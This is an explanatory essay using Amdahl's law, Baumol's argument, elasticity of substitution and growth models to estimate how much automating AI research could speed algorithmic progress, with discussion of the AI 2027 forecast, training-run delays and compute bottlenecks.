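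Amdahl's formula still holds here. A single processor would spend only about 0.0005% of its time on the sequential part of the enlarged problem, and with that figure the formula also gives a speedup of 1,019. Gustafson changed the job, which changed f. But Amdahl's law was a poor guide to what parallel computers would achieve, because people who applied it kept the size of the problem fixed.

Researchers who use AI to write their code could likewise take on a bigger project. In the 100-hour project, a researcher might still work 100 hours and spend 50 of them on the steps that AI can't do. In the other 50 hours, AI could write and debug code that would have taken her 500 hours. She would get through 550 hours' worth of work, a scaled speedup of 5.5 instead of 1.8.

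Whether she has done 5.5 times as much research depends on what she uses the extra code for. She could use it to test her new form of attention on twenty model sizes instead of two. This adds little to the work of choosing the question, so Gustafson's formula fits, but the answer is more reliable rather than ten times as valuable. Or she could use it to test ten different ideas. She would then have to choose ten questions and judge ten results, so the human work would grow along with the code and the ceiling of 2 would apply again. Sandia's scientists could refine a grid without more loading time, but much of the human work in research must be repeated for each new experiment. The extra experiments also need compute, which the example ignores.

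In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) tried to estimate how much faster algorithms would improve if AI made coding about 100 times faster while people kept choosing and interpreting the experiments. Their forecast accompanies *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027.

| What changes once coding is fast and cheap | Guessed effect on algorithmic progress |
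|---|---|
| A company can concentrate its compute on the most urgent project, because the next experiment is ready when the last one ends | 1.5 to 3 times |
| Teams look for ways to run smaller experiments | 1.2 to 2 times |
| AI catches bugs beforehand and stops runs that have already given an answer | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Each experiment tests more | 1.1 to 1.5 times |
| Copies of one AI share the same blind spots | 0.8 to 1 times |

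Together these guesses give a speedup of 5.8, which they lowered to 5. If the mix of work stayed fixed, a hundredfold speedup in coding would produce an overall speedup of 5 only if coding had taken up about 81% of working time. If coding had taken up half, the overall speedup would be just under 2. The difference between 2 and 5 is therefore their estimate of what a company gains by reorganising its research around faster coding.

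The estimate may well be too high. When Kokotajlo and Lifland applied the same method to an AI that does all of the research, it gave a speedup of 417. They found this implausible and relied instead on surveys, which pointed to about 25. One of those surveys asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies about a large increase in AI labour. Their estimates for separate effects typically multiplied to about 14, but they answered about 5 when asked directly about overall progress. People who estimate each gain separately seem to count some of the same gains twice. Kokotajlo and Lifland also note that an excellent coder would probably help somewhat in choosing experiments, which would raise the estimate.

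### The dispute over AI 2027

Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast much greater speedups for the later stages of the scenario. If the mix of work stayed the same and progress rose in proportion to effort, Amdahl's law would allow each of these speedups only if very little human work remained.

| Milestone in the forecast | Speedup of algorithmic progress | Largest human-only share that allows it | The same share of a 2,000-hour working year |
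|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 20% | 400 hours |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 4% | 80 hours |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 0.4% | 8 hours |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | 0.05% | 1 hour |

If progress rises less than proportionally with effort, the permitted shares are even smaller.

Newman (2025), in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, thought the AI 2027 timeline unrealistic. According to the forecast, people working without AI and without more compute would need well over a century to get from today's AI to superintelligence. The scenario fits this work into a few years, which is possible only if AI speeds up nearly all of it. But besides running experiments, AI research includes cleaning data, designing tests of model capabilities, managing training runs, checking for safety and many other activities. Newman expected some of these to be much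 harder to automate than others. The discussion under his post includes an example with 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work. If AI is superb at 190 of them but gives no help with the other ten, those ten make up at least 1% of the work, so research can go at most 100 times faster.

Kokotajlo and Lifland had anticipated this. They imagined an AI that chooses experiments superbly but doesn't speed up the work of carrying them out, which takes half of researchers' time. They argued that progress could still more than double because the experiments would be better. For example, suppose a team usually needs ten experiments to find one improvement, and each takes people 20 hours to carry out. If AI chose so well that two experiments were enough, people would spend 40 hours per improvement instead of 200, even though each experiment would still take 20 hours.

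The argument is sound within limits, since Amdahl's law limits how fast a team finishes a given list of experiments, not how good the list is. The potential gain is also large. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight acquaintances who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone were as good as the company's best people instead of its median. For skill at choosing and interpreting experiments alone, the median answer was 3.25 times. But Newman replied that AI research isn't simply the product of two factors, and that better choices don't reduce every kind of work. A safety check before release takes as long whether the improvement came from two experiments or ten. He also expected AI to learn to choose experiments well only after it had learned to carry them out. The record up to 2026 supports him, since AI writes most of the code at Anthropic while people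 still have an advantage in choosing questions. Better choices are therefore least likely to raise the ceiling while automation is partial, which is when the ceiling matters.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, changed Newman's mind by replying that each milestone describes what AI can do at its weakest point. A superhuman coder has to outdo every research engineer at all of their engineering work, and a superhuman AI researcher has to outdo human researchers at whatever task would otherwise hold up the research. Greenblatt thinks such an AI would probably have to match the best human experts at basically everything except vision. So once AI reaches the second milestone, by definition no step has to wait for a person. The definition also requires the AI to work 30 times faster than the best researcher. In the example with 200 activities, an AI that was only as good as people at the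 last ten, but 30 times faster, would raise the limit from 100 to 3,000.

Newman accepted this in *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*. He withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each milestone, and said he might instead raise his estimate of how long the milestones take to reach. An AI that must be good at everything is harder to build than one that is good at what people with the job title "AI researcher" do. Running an AI 30 times faster also doesn't make up for a missing skill, such as choosing experiments well.

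Greenblatt's reply settles the logical question, but Amdahl's law still applies between the superhuman coder and superhuman AI researcher milestones, because some steps still need people. The forecast has the speedup grow exponentially from 5 to 25 over this period. Halfway through, it is about 11, which with a fixed mix of work requires a human-only share of no more than 9%. If a few hard-to-automate steps took up more than that until shortly before the second milestone, the speedup would stay lower for most of the period and rise steeply at the end, and the period would last longer.

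How long that period lasts depends on how unevenly AI acquires skills. Lifland expects less unevenness than Newman does, because a coding task that takes a person months is usually vague and has intermediate results that are hard to check, so AI that can do such tasks will probably have many of the other skills that research requires. If he is right, AI will take over the last human steps soon after it takes over coding. Newman still has doubts about progress on messy tasks without checkable answers, and about whether speedups of this size are possible with roughly constant supplies of compute, real-world data and human experts. Kokotajlo and Lifland replaced their forecast with a new model in December 2025, but these questions do not depend on the new model's dates.

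*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* argues for large speedups by asking readers to imagine a company with the same total compute as today's laboratories but fewer researchers and much less time to think. Anyone who expects that company to make far less progress, it argues, should also expect a huge number of fast automated researchers to make far more. This is a useful check on the belief that compute is all that matters. Under Amdahl's assumptions, however, slowing down one step can hurt a company much more than speeding it up can help. If a step takes half the time, doing it ten times slower makes the whole job take 5.5 times as long, while doing it ten times faster makes the job only 1.8 times faster.

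### Training runs as a delay that no person causes

Some steps would take time even if they required no human work. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies Amdahl's law to science in general, which includes steps such as collecting samples from the ocean floor or building a factory to test an idea at scale. Most AI research needs neither, but it does have to wait for computations to finish. Since α includes only the hours that people would spend, this waiting would remain even at α = 1.

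The longest single wait is usually for the training run that produces a new model. Suppose a company does research for twelve months and then trains a model for three. If AI makes the research ten times faster, the cycle shrinks from 15 months to 4.2, which is 3.6 times faster. Even if the research were instant, the cycle would take three months, which is five times faster. Companies lose less time than this suggests because they continue their research during a training run, but that research has to rely on the old model. If progress depends on each generation of AI helping to build a better one, every round has to include a training run.

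Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that the time needed for training runs would probably delay a self-sustaining acceleration rather than prevent it. Some improvements, such as better instructions for a model or better software around it, don't need a new run. When a company learns to train more efficiently, it can also choose to use the gain for a more capable model, a shorter run, or both. For example, it could use a thirtyfold gain to cut the run to a third of its length and put the remaining factor of ten towards a more capable model. Fast progress would favour shorter runs, since a model that took months to train might be out of date by the time it was finished.

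If each run takes a fixed fraction k of the time of the one before, the run times form a geometric series. If the first run takes two months, the total can never exceed 2/(1 − k) months, however many runs follow. That limit is 20 months for k = 0.9 and 8 months for k = 0.75.

| Each run compared with the one before | Total time for ten runs | Length of the tenth run | Total for any number of runs |
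|---|---|---|---|
| Same length | 20 months | 2 months | No limit |
| 10% shorter | 13 months | 3 weeks | 20 months |
| 25% shorter | 7.5 months | 5 days | 8 months |

The last column is a mathematical limit, not a forecast, because no real run can take zero time. The rows for ten runs are more useful and show that even modest shortening saves months. Eth and Davidson add that efficiency gains a company uses to shorten runs are not available for more capable models, so research has to yield enough for both. They concede that this may be impossible.

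Forethought, the research organisation that published their report, estimated how much this trade would slow acceleration in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). It assumed that, without retraining, the efficiency of AI software would have to double about five times before the pace of progress doubled. With retraining, a sixth doubling is needed to halve the length of the training run, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. Retraining slows the most extreme scenarios much more. If one doubling of efficiency would otherwise be enough to double the pace of progress, retraining raises the requirement to two.

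In a separate simulation, Forethought found a much longer delay. The simulation started at full automation, and retraining made the acceleration take about three times as long with an initial training run of 100 days, and about twice as long with one of 30 days. The 20% estimate is lower because it assumes that companies gradually shorten their runs as research speeds up, so the runs are already brief when AI takes over the last steps. The delay is therefore greatest if automation is sudden, without a long period of partial automation in which companies can shorten their runs.

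Both estimates also assume that a model needing half the computation will train in half the time on the same chips. Forethought warns that the delay could be much longer if the chips cannot share the work well enough. This is close to Amdahl's original problem, because a training run is a long series of small adjustments to a model, each starting from the result of the one before.

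## How far one research task can make up for another

Under Amdahl's law, extra code adds nothing without more design and checking to match. In real research, more of one task can partly make up for less of another. For example, a researcher who can test a new form of attention on many model sizes instead of a few may need less judgement to interpret the result. If tasks can substitute for each other enough in this way, AI that does half of the research tasks could raise research effort well beyond the factor of 2 that Amdahl's law allows.

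### Baumol's lagging activities

In 1967 the economist William Baumol considered an economy in which productivity keeps rising in some work, such as manufacturing, but hardly changes in other work, such as live music. A string quartet takes as long to play as it did two centuries ago. Wages rise in both kinds of work, because musicians would otherwise leave for factory jobs, so music becomes more expensive relative to manufactured goods. If people still want both in roughly the old proportions, the lagging work takes up a growing share of workers and of total cost, and the economy's growth slows towards the rate of productivity growth in that work.

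The same thing can happen inside a laboratory. Suppose a project takes 50 hours of coding and 50 hours of judgement, both cost the same per hour, and AI doubles coding productivity every year.

| Year | Hours of coding | Hours of judgement | Judgement's share of the cost | Increase in projects over the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50% | |
| 1 | 25 | 50 | 67% | 33% |
| 2 | 12.5 | 50 | 80% | 20% |
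| 3 | 6.3 | 50 | 89% | 11% |
| 4 | 3.1 | 50 | 94% | 6% |

Coding improves as fast in the fourth year as in the first, but by then it accounts for so little of the cost that the improvement hardly matters. Amdahl's law limits the total gain to a factor of 2. Baumol adds the link to cost, which makes it possible to look for bottlenecks in a company's accounts.

Stanford economist Charles Jones applies this reasoning to software in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), a talk he gave at the university. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy. He calculates that unlimited software would make the country only about 2% richer, because people would still need everything else. His point also applies to AI research, but coding makes up far more than 2% of that work.

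### The elasticity of substitution

The figure of 2% depends on how well extra software can make up for a shortage of other inputs. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is how strongly the mix of two inputs responds to their relative price. If coding becomes 10% cheaper relative to judgement and laboratories respond by using about 5% more coding per unit of judgement, σ is 0.5. They then spend less on coding relative to judgement, because the relative price of coding fell by more than its relative use rose.

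At σ = 0, laboratories use inputs in the same proportions whatever their prices, as in Amdahl's law. At σ = 1, the share of spending that goes to each input stays constant as prices change. Economists call inputs complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. Baumol's argument applies to complements, where the input that improves more slowly takes a growing share of spending. Adding more of one input raises output only up to a limit if the inputs are complements, but without limit if σ is 1 or more.

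The 2% comes from a model in Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, which Charles Jones wrote with another Stanford economist. They show that if a group of tasks has a share s of total cost, and its output becomes unlimited while nothing else changes, total output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

With s = 2%, the gain is 0.9% at σ = 0.3, 2% at σ = 0.5 and 6% at σ = 0.75. If AI instead did a third of the economy's work (their rough stand-in for all cognitive work) with unlimited productivity, output would rise by 50% at σ = 0.5 and more than triple at σ = 0.75. So σ matters much more when AI takes over a large share of the work.

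"Nothing else changes" is a strong condition because it leaves the people who make software today with nothing to do. If they took up other work and were as good at it as anyone else, the gain from unlimited software at σ = 0.5 would be about 4% instead of 2%. The gain is still small, but in a laboratory where AI takes over half of the research tasks, it matters a great deal whether the freed researchers can switch to the remaining tasks.

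### The human ceiling

Tadepalli divides AI research into tasks, applies σ to them, and lets researchers move between them. In his model, AI cannot do some of the tasks, however many copies a company runs, and on the others AI and people are perfect substitutes. He separates the tasks because simpler growth models treat research labour as a single quantity. He finds it implausible that, as those models imply, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

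Let L be the labour that people supply and X the labour that AI supplies, both in units of human work. If a company divides both among the tasks as well as possible, its research effort is

R = [α^(1/σ) X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − α)^(1/σ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

This holds as long as AI labour is plentiful for the tasks it has to cover, or more exactly as long as α is no larger than X/(L + X). The exponents look forbidding, but at σ = 0.5 they reduce to whole numbers:

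R = 1/(α²/X + (1 − α)²/L)

If AI labour is unlimited, the first term in the brackets becomes zero and R becomes L/(1 − α)². For α = 0.5, R is four times what the people would supply alone.

One factor of 2 comes from people, who now spend all their time on half of the tasks, so each of those tasks gets twice as much work. Under Amdahl's assumptions, that would be the whole gain. The other factor of 2 arises because automated work is now so abundant that it partly makes up for the scarcity of human work. In the attention project, the researcher finishes twice as many studies, and each has better code and more tests behind it, so an hour of her judgement achieves more.

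The same step works for any σ below 1. The exponent (σ − 1)/σ is then negative, so the term with X shrinks to zero as X grows. What remains is [(1 − α)^(1/σ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)), and multiplying out the exponents gives the general form of the human ceiling:

L(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

At σ = 0 the exponent is −1, and the ceiling is L/(1 − α), the same as in Amdahl's law. L is 1 in the table, so the entries are multiples of the research effort that people would supply without AI.

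| Automated share α | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | About 6 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 100 | About 370 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 10,000 | About 134,000 |

Tadepalli uses 0.61 as his main estimate. The choice of σ changes the ceiling by a factor of 3 at α = 0.5 and by a factor of more than 1,000 at α = 0.99. So the people who do the last 1% of the work look like a severe limit at σ = 0 but hardly any limit at σ = 0.61. The larger entries deserve little trust because they assume that σ stays the same however uneven the mix of research tasks becomes, and nobody has observed a laboratory that does thousands of times more of some tasks than of others.

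### When AI labour runs out first

A ceiling only matters to a company with enough AI labour to get near it. Suppose AI can supply ten times as much labour as the company's people, so L = 1 and X = 10, and σ is 0.61. At α = 0.5, research effort is about 4.3, not far below the ceiling of 6. At α = 0.9, it is about 11, far below the ceiling of about 370.

The reason is that total labour, counting both people and AI, is only 11. In this model research effort can never exceed L + X, and it falls below that limit when labour is divided unevenly, because the tasks are complementary. At α = 0.9 the company can already divide its labour almost evenly. Once α passes 10/11, or about 0.91, AI alone would give each automated task less labour than people give each of theirs. Some people therefore help with automated tasks, and research effort stays at 11 however much further α rises.

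| Automated share α | X = 10 | X = 100 | Unlimited X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.3 | 5.5 | About 6 |
| 0.9 | 11 | 68 | About 370 |
| 0.99 | 11 | 101 | About 134,000 |

At α = 0.5, ten times as much AI labour raises research effort by less than a third because the human steps limit it, so a company should try to automate more tasks. At α = 0.99, the same increase raises effort about ninefold and the human steps barely matter, so the company should try to run more or cheaper agents.

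This also means σ can matter less than the table of ceilings suggests. With X = 10 and α = 0.9, research effort would be 10 at σ = 0 and 11 at σ = 0.61. To reach the ceiling of 134,000, a company with 1,000 researchers would need AI labour equal to at least 134 million people. OpenAI has reported 5.7 workdays of agent time for every workday of its research staff. Even if an agent's day were worth as much as a person's, X would be closer to 10 than to 100, and the amount of AI labour would become the limit well before α reached 0.9.

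### Benjamin Jones on bottlenecks in research

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Northwestern University economist Benjamin Jones reaches similar conclusions for research in any field. He argues that predicting how much AI will speed up a field requires assumptions about three quantities: the share of research tasks that AI and other machines do, how productive they are at those tasks, and how strong the bottlenecks between tasks are. He writes the strength of bottlenecks as θ, where σ = 1/(1 − θ), so his usual value of θ = −1 means σ = 0.5.

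His model starts from a research budget instead of a fixed staff. A laboratory divides its budget between people and machines, at given prices, to make the fastest progress. When machines become slightly more productive, progress speeds up by the percentage gain in their productivity times their share of research spending. In the United States, about a third of research spending goes to things other than labour, so a 1% gain would speed up progress by about a third of 1%.

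Large improvements do less than this rule suggests, because the machines' share of spending falls as the machines get better. Benjamin Jones works out several extreme cases for σ = 0.5, in which machines initially do half of the tasks and account for a third of spending.

| Change | Progress per dollar speeds up by |
|---|---|
| Machines become infinitely productive at the tasks they already do | 2.25 times |
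| The same, but only for half of the machine tasks, because the rest need telescopes, buildings and the like | 1.44 times |
| Machines take over every human task, at their old average productivity | 2.25 times |
| Machines become infinitely productive and take over 25% of the human tasks | 4 times |
| Machines become infinitely productive and take over 90% of the human tasks | 225 times |

Neither infinite productivity nor full automation speeds up progress much alone, but the two together can speed it up a great deal. Full automation yields only a factor of 2.25 in this example because the new machines are better value than people, but not vastly better. To speed up progress tenfold, AI would have to take over at least roughly half of the tasks people do now, however productive it became. If it took over 60%, machines would need to become about 100 times as productive, and if it took over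 80%, about 10 times. Benjamin Jones concludes that what Dario Amodei calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would not transform a field in which people still had to do most of their present tasks.

He expects AI to do more for fields that consist almost entirely of thinking, such as pure mathematics and software design. AI research resembles software design in some ways, but it also depends on experiments that need a lot of computing power, so it doesn't clearly belong in that group.

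He says in his paper that Amdahl's law corresponds to θ = −1, or σ = 0.5, whereas Tadepalli's formula gives Amdahl's ceiling at σ = 0. Both can be right because they differ in whether people move between tasks. If people stay at their old tasks, the abundance of the automated tasks alone yields a factor of 1/(1 − α) at σ = 0.5. If they move to the remaining tasks, their extra work yields the same factor at σ = 0. People move in Tadepalli's model, so at σ = 0.5 the two factors multiply.

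### Estimates of σ for research tasks

Most models of AI and growth set σ between 0.5 and 0.67. According to Tadepalli, these values draw on estimates of how easily capital replaces labour in the economy as a whole. Such estimates may be wrong for a laboratory. Tadepalli takes his own value, 0.61, from a model by Epoch AI and, because he is unsure of it, also tries values from 0 to 0.83.

Jones and Tonetti give a reason to think Tadepalli's σ is too high. When wages rise relative to the price of machines, firms use more machines in tasks that are already automated, and they also automate new tasks. Estimates of σ between capital and labour include both responses, but σ between tasks should include only the first, so these estimates are upper limits on it. A review of many such studies found 0.3, and two recent papers found 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti therefore use 0.3. At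 that value, the human ceiling is 2.7 for α = 0.5 and 27 for α = 0.9, much closer to Amdahl's 2 and 10 than to Tadepalli's 6 and 370.

They also point out that the share of American business income going to the owners of computers rose to about 4.3% around 2000 and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though the amount of computing has grown enormously. This is what we would expect from Baumol's argument if computing and other inputs are complements. The opposite is happening at AI companies, where spending on AI has been rising quickly. At Anthropic, internal use of Claude, valued at list prices, overtook personnel expenses in April 2026. But this doesn't show that σ is above 1 in AI research. Each task that AI takes over moves some cost from wages to computing, so if AI takes over tasks fast enough, its share of spending can rise even though the tasks are complements.

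Evidence from research itself is scarce. Benjamin Jones cites a study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which used differences between the people on research teams to estimate how their contributions combine. In hundreds of scientific and technical fields, the contributions were always complements, and in the median field σ was about 0.5. This is more relevant than data on factories, but it concerns colleagues, who can often do some of the same tasks. Coding and choosing a question may be harder to substitute for each other.

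He also suggests asking whether progress has ever exploded because researchers became vastly better at one important task. Economists once did their statistical calculations by hand. A computer now does in a minute what would have taken him a lifetime, yet economics has not sped up by nearly as much. Charles Jones makes the same observation in an essay with the same title as his talk, noting that computers invert matrices very quickly but people still decide which matrix to invert. These examples are good evidence that σ is below 1 in most research. They don't help much in determining whether it is 0.3 or 0.6, a difference that changes the ceiling by a factor of ten or more when a high share of research is automated.

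The *AI 2027* forecast gives another, indirect estimate. It guesses that making coding about 100 times faster would produce a fivefold speedup, which implies a σ of a little under 0.6 if coding takes up half of the working time. The guess may well be too high, which would make σ lower. The guess also relies on researchers reorganising their work around faster coding, so σ probably depends on how long they have had to adapt. In the first week after coding speeds up, they still have the same projects and habits, and σ may be close to 0. A year later, they may have found many ways to use extra code in place of extra thought, which would raise σ.

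A single number also leaves out differences between pairs of tasks. More careful coding can replace a lot of debugging, but debugging can't replace a decision about what to build. The human ceiling depends most on how well the tasks that AI does can make up for those it can't do, and no published estimate isolates that. Benjamin Jones proposes to measure it by experiment, starting from a test such as PaperBench, which breaks the replication of 20 machine learning papers into 8,316 individually gradable tasks. Researchers could vary how much work goes into some of the tasks and observe how much the overall result improves. Until someone does this inside an AI company, a range of about 0.3 to 0.6 seems reasonable, with the lower half more likely if the remaining human tasks are mostly decisions.

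### Experiments as a limit on fully automated research

The analysis so far has treated labour as the only input to research. At α = 1, research effort in Tadepalli's model is limited only by how many AI researchers a company can run. But he leaves out experimental compute, which he calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. A company with a million automated researchers and the same chips as before would have many more ideas but couldn't run more experiments to test them. It would run fewer if the automated researchers used chips that could have run experiments.

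In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ between experimental compute and labour. They collected data on staff, wages, compute and its price at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, giving 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Their method assumes that companies buy the cheapest combination of compute and labour for the research they want. By the definition of σ, compute per employee should then rise by about σ percent when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute.

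This method gives an estimate of 2.58 for σ, which means that when wages rose by 10% relative to the price of compute, companies used about 28% more research compute per employee. That would make compute and labour strong substitutes, so abundant AI labour could largely make up for a shortage of chips.

Whitfill and Wu then considered that a given amount of compute allows fewer useful experiments as models grow, because an experiment on a tiny model may reveal little about how a method will work in the largest one. So they replaced compute with the number of experiments a company can run near the scale of the leading models. This number is research compute divided by the compute needed to train a leading model, multiplied by a factor for how far researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs. If research compute is a third of training compute and a test at a thousandth of full scale is informative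 enough, a company can run about 333 experiments. If the next leading model takes ten times as much compute to train and research compute stays the same, the company can run about 33.

With experiments measured in this way, σ was estimated at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from 0, which would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments. The two estimates differ because computing power has become much cheaper relative to wages, while an experiment near the frontier has become more expensive. Companies shifted their spending towards compute, which suggests that they were substituting it for labour if its price was falling, but that they couldn't easily do without it if its price was rising.

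We can't tell from the data which answer is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Their estimates of σ would be the same for any constant ratio, but both could be wrong if the ratio changed over time. The second estimate could be badly wrong, because a constant ratio means that the number of frontier experiments never changed. The ratio is uncertain even for 2024. By the other estimate, OpenAI used 90% of its R&D compute that year for experiments and 10% for final training runs, though the two sources may define experiments differently.

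The first estimate is fragile too. Companies may have bought more compute mainly because bigger AI models worked better, not because compute could replace staff, which would make σ look higher than it is. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute in another way, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which would make compute and staff complements instead of substitutes. They also note that if raw compute were the right measure, accounting for the size of the leading AI models should have left the estimate unchanged. It fell to about zero, so the first model is probably missing something. The second model gave values near or below zero in every check, but it assumes a constant number of experiments, so it only weakly supports such a strong conclusion.

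Suppose a fully automated laboratory spends half its money on experiments and half on AI labour. If AI labour becomes unlimited and experimental compute stays the same, research effort rises by a factor of 2^(σ/(1−σ)), so the gain depends heavily on σ.

| σ between experiments and labour | Largest possible increase in research effort |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 16 times |
| 0.89 | About 300 times |
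| 1 or more | No limit |

The exact point at which complements become substitutes therefore matters less than it may seem. At an elasticity of substitution of 0.89, the limit exists in theory but would hardly constrain research for a long time. At 0.5, it would hold back fully automated research about as much as human work holds back half-automated research under Amdahl's law.

Better algorithms don't automatically remove this limit. They make experiments more efficient, but they do the same for training the leading model, so the number of experiments a company can run at that model's scale stays the same. For experiments to stop being a bottleneck, AI researchers would have to learn more from each one. They could design tests more carefully, drop hopeless ideas before running anything, or predict from small models how a method will behave in large ones. If AI could predict well enough that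 tests at a ten-thousandth of full scale were as informative as tests at a thousandth are now, a company could run ten times as many useful experiments on the same chips.

How far AI labour can replace large experiments depends on the kind of improvement. Tadepalli cites a reconstruction of algorithmic progress from 2012 to 2023 that accounts for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency. Changes whose benefit depends on the scale of the model contributed a factor of 2,700, and changes that help equally at any scale contributed only about 2.6. If future improvements are similar, a test at one small size will often wrongly predict how a change affects a large model. Tests at several small sizes might still reveal the trend, so AI labour could replace some large experiments, but not the final check that the trend continues.

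## What growth models say about a fixed, rising and complete automated share

The remaining human work limits research effort at any given moment. How fast algorithms improve in later years also depends on how much harder new ideas become to find, because each improvement uses up a relatively easy one. Analyses of automated AI research usually describe this effect with a growth model that Charles Jones published in 1995.

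### Ideas that get harder to find

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review what models of this kind imply for AI. In Jones's model, the level of technology A grows at the rate

δR^λ A^(−β)

R is research effort, and δ is a constant that converts effort into progress. The exponent λ describes how much duplicated effort reduces the gain from doing more research at once. Doubling the effort makes technology grow twice as fast at λ = 1, but only √2, or about 1.4, times as fast at λ = 0.5. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 0.5, quadrupling A halves the growth rate that the same effort produces.

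Technology can therefore grow at a steady rate only if research effort keeps rising. R^λ has to grow as fast as A^β, so A grows λ/β times as fast as R. If effort doubles every year and λ/β is 1/3, A grows by about 26% a year. If effort stops growing, A still rises, but by a smaller percentage each year.

This fits the record of the leading economies, where the number of researchers has grown greatly for more than a century while technology has improved at a roughly constant rate. Economists call the model semi-endogenous because research causes progress, but the long-run rate of progress depends on growth in the number of researchers, which the model doesn't explain.

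### Estimates of the returns to research

The ratio λ/β, called the returns to research, or r, is the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that r is about 1/3 for the economy as a whole. At that value, cumulative research effort has to double three times, or grow eightfold, for technology to double. For semiconductors, r is about 5, assuming that researchers in that industry did not benefit from discoveries made elsewhere.

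Epoch AI's *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) has the most detailed estimates of r for software. The basic method is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of cumulative research effort. In image recognition, for example, algorithmic efficiency doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. If cumulative research effort had doubled every twelve months, r would be 12/9, or about 1.3. Epoch AI used more careful statistics than this, and measured effort by counting the people who had published on both computer vision and deep learning.

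| Field | Central estimate of r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (use of data) | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Boolean satisfiability solvers | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |

The central estimates are as Eth and Davidson report them. For the chess program Stockfish, which has the best data, Epoch AI found an r of 0.825. Image recognition is probably the closest of these fields to language models, because both rely on deep learning and the estimate concerns computing power. The interval for image recognition includes values above and below 1, the value that matters most. Eth and Davidson also mention a preliminary analysis by Epoch AI that suggested r was at least as high for language models.

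The intervals understate the true uncertainty. Counting authors doesn't measure their skill or how long they worked. Progress may also attract researchers, in which case effort and progress would rise together even if extra effort achieved little. The link between effort and progress was statistically significant in the chess data, but Epoch AI could not correct for this problem and so considered the link weak evidence. Computing power also grew throughout the period and may have caused some of the progress that these estimates attribute to researchers.

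Eth and Davidson adjust the estimates upwards. They think r could be up to twice as high if it includes improvements made after a model's initial training, and perhaps twice as high again if it includes new capabilities as well as savings in computing power. Their best guess is about 1 to 4. They acknowledge that holding hardware constant could lower r significantly, but they don't estimate by how much, so the range may be too high. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, uses 1.25. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls the evidence that r is high enough for software progress to accelerate "not conclusive", which seems right.

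### A share that rises once and stops

Suppose a laboratory doubles its staff every year, and λ and β are both 0.5, so r is 1. Without AI, its algorithmic efficiency also doubles every year. Agents then take over half of its research tasks at once, and no more after that. If AI labour is abundant and σ is 0.5, research effort jumps to four times what the staff would supply alone. It then keeps doubling every year, as the staff does.

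| Years after the jump | Pace of progress compared with before | A compared with its level without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times | Equal |
| 1 | 1.5 times | 1.7 times |
| 2 | 1.3 times | 2.3 times |
| 4 | 1.1 times | 3.1 times |
| 10 | About the same | 3.9 times |
| Eventually | The same | 4 times |

Progress is twice as fast at first because the square root of 4 is 2. The laboratory then reaches the harder ideas sooner than it would have without AI, but its effort grows no faster than before, so the pace falls back. A ends up four times higher than it would have been and stays that way. Since A doubles every year, this is a lasting lead of two years.

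The laboratory would have needed the same two years to quadruple its staff. Whatever the value of r, a one-off jump in effort is worth as much time as the staff would have taken to grow by the same factor. In a field whose staff grew by only 5% a year, a fourfold jump would eventually be worth about 28 years of ordinary progress, though most of that gain would take decades to arrive.

More or cheaper agents don't change the outcome once effort is near the ceiling. In Tadepalli's model, too, growth slows when AI becomes more efficient but still can't do the remaining tasks. If the laboratory also stopped hiring, there would still be a burst of progress, but growth would then fall towards zero.

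### A human-only share that keeps shrinking

If agents take over half of the remaining human tasks every year, the human-only share falls from 1/2 to 1/4 to 1/8 and so on. The staff stays the same in this example, so any change in the ceiling comes from automation.

| Year | Automated share α | Human ceiling at σ = 0 | Human ceiling at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 4 | 16 |
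| 2 | 0.875 | 8 | 64 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 16 | 256 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 32 | 1,024 |

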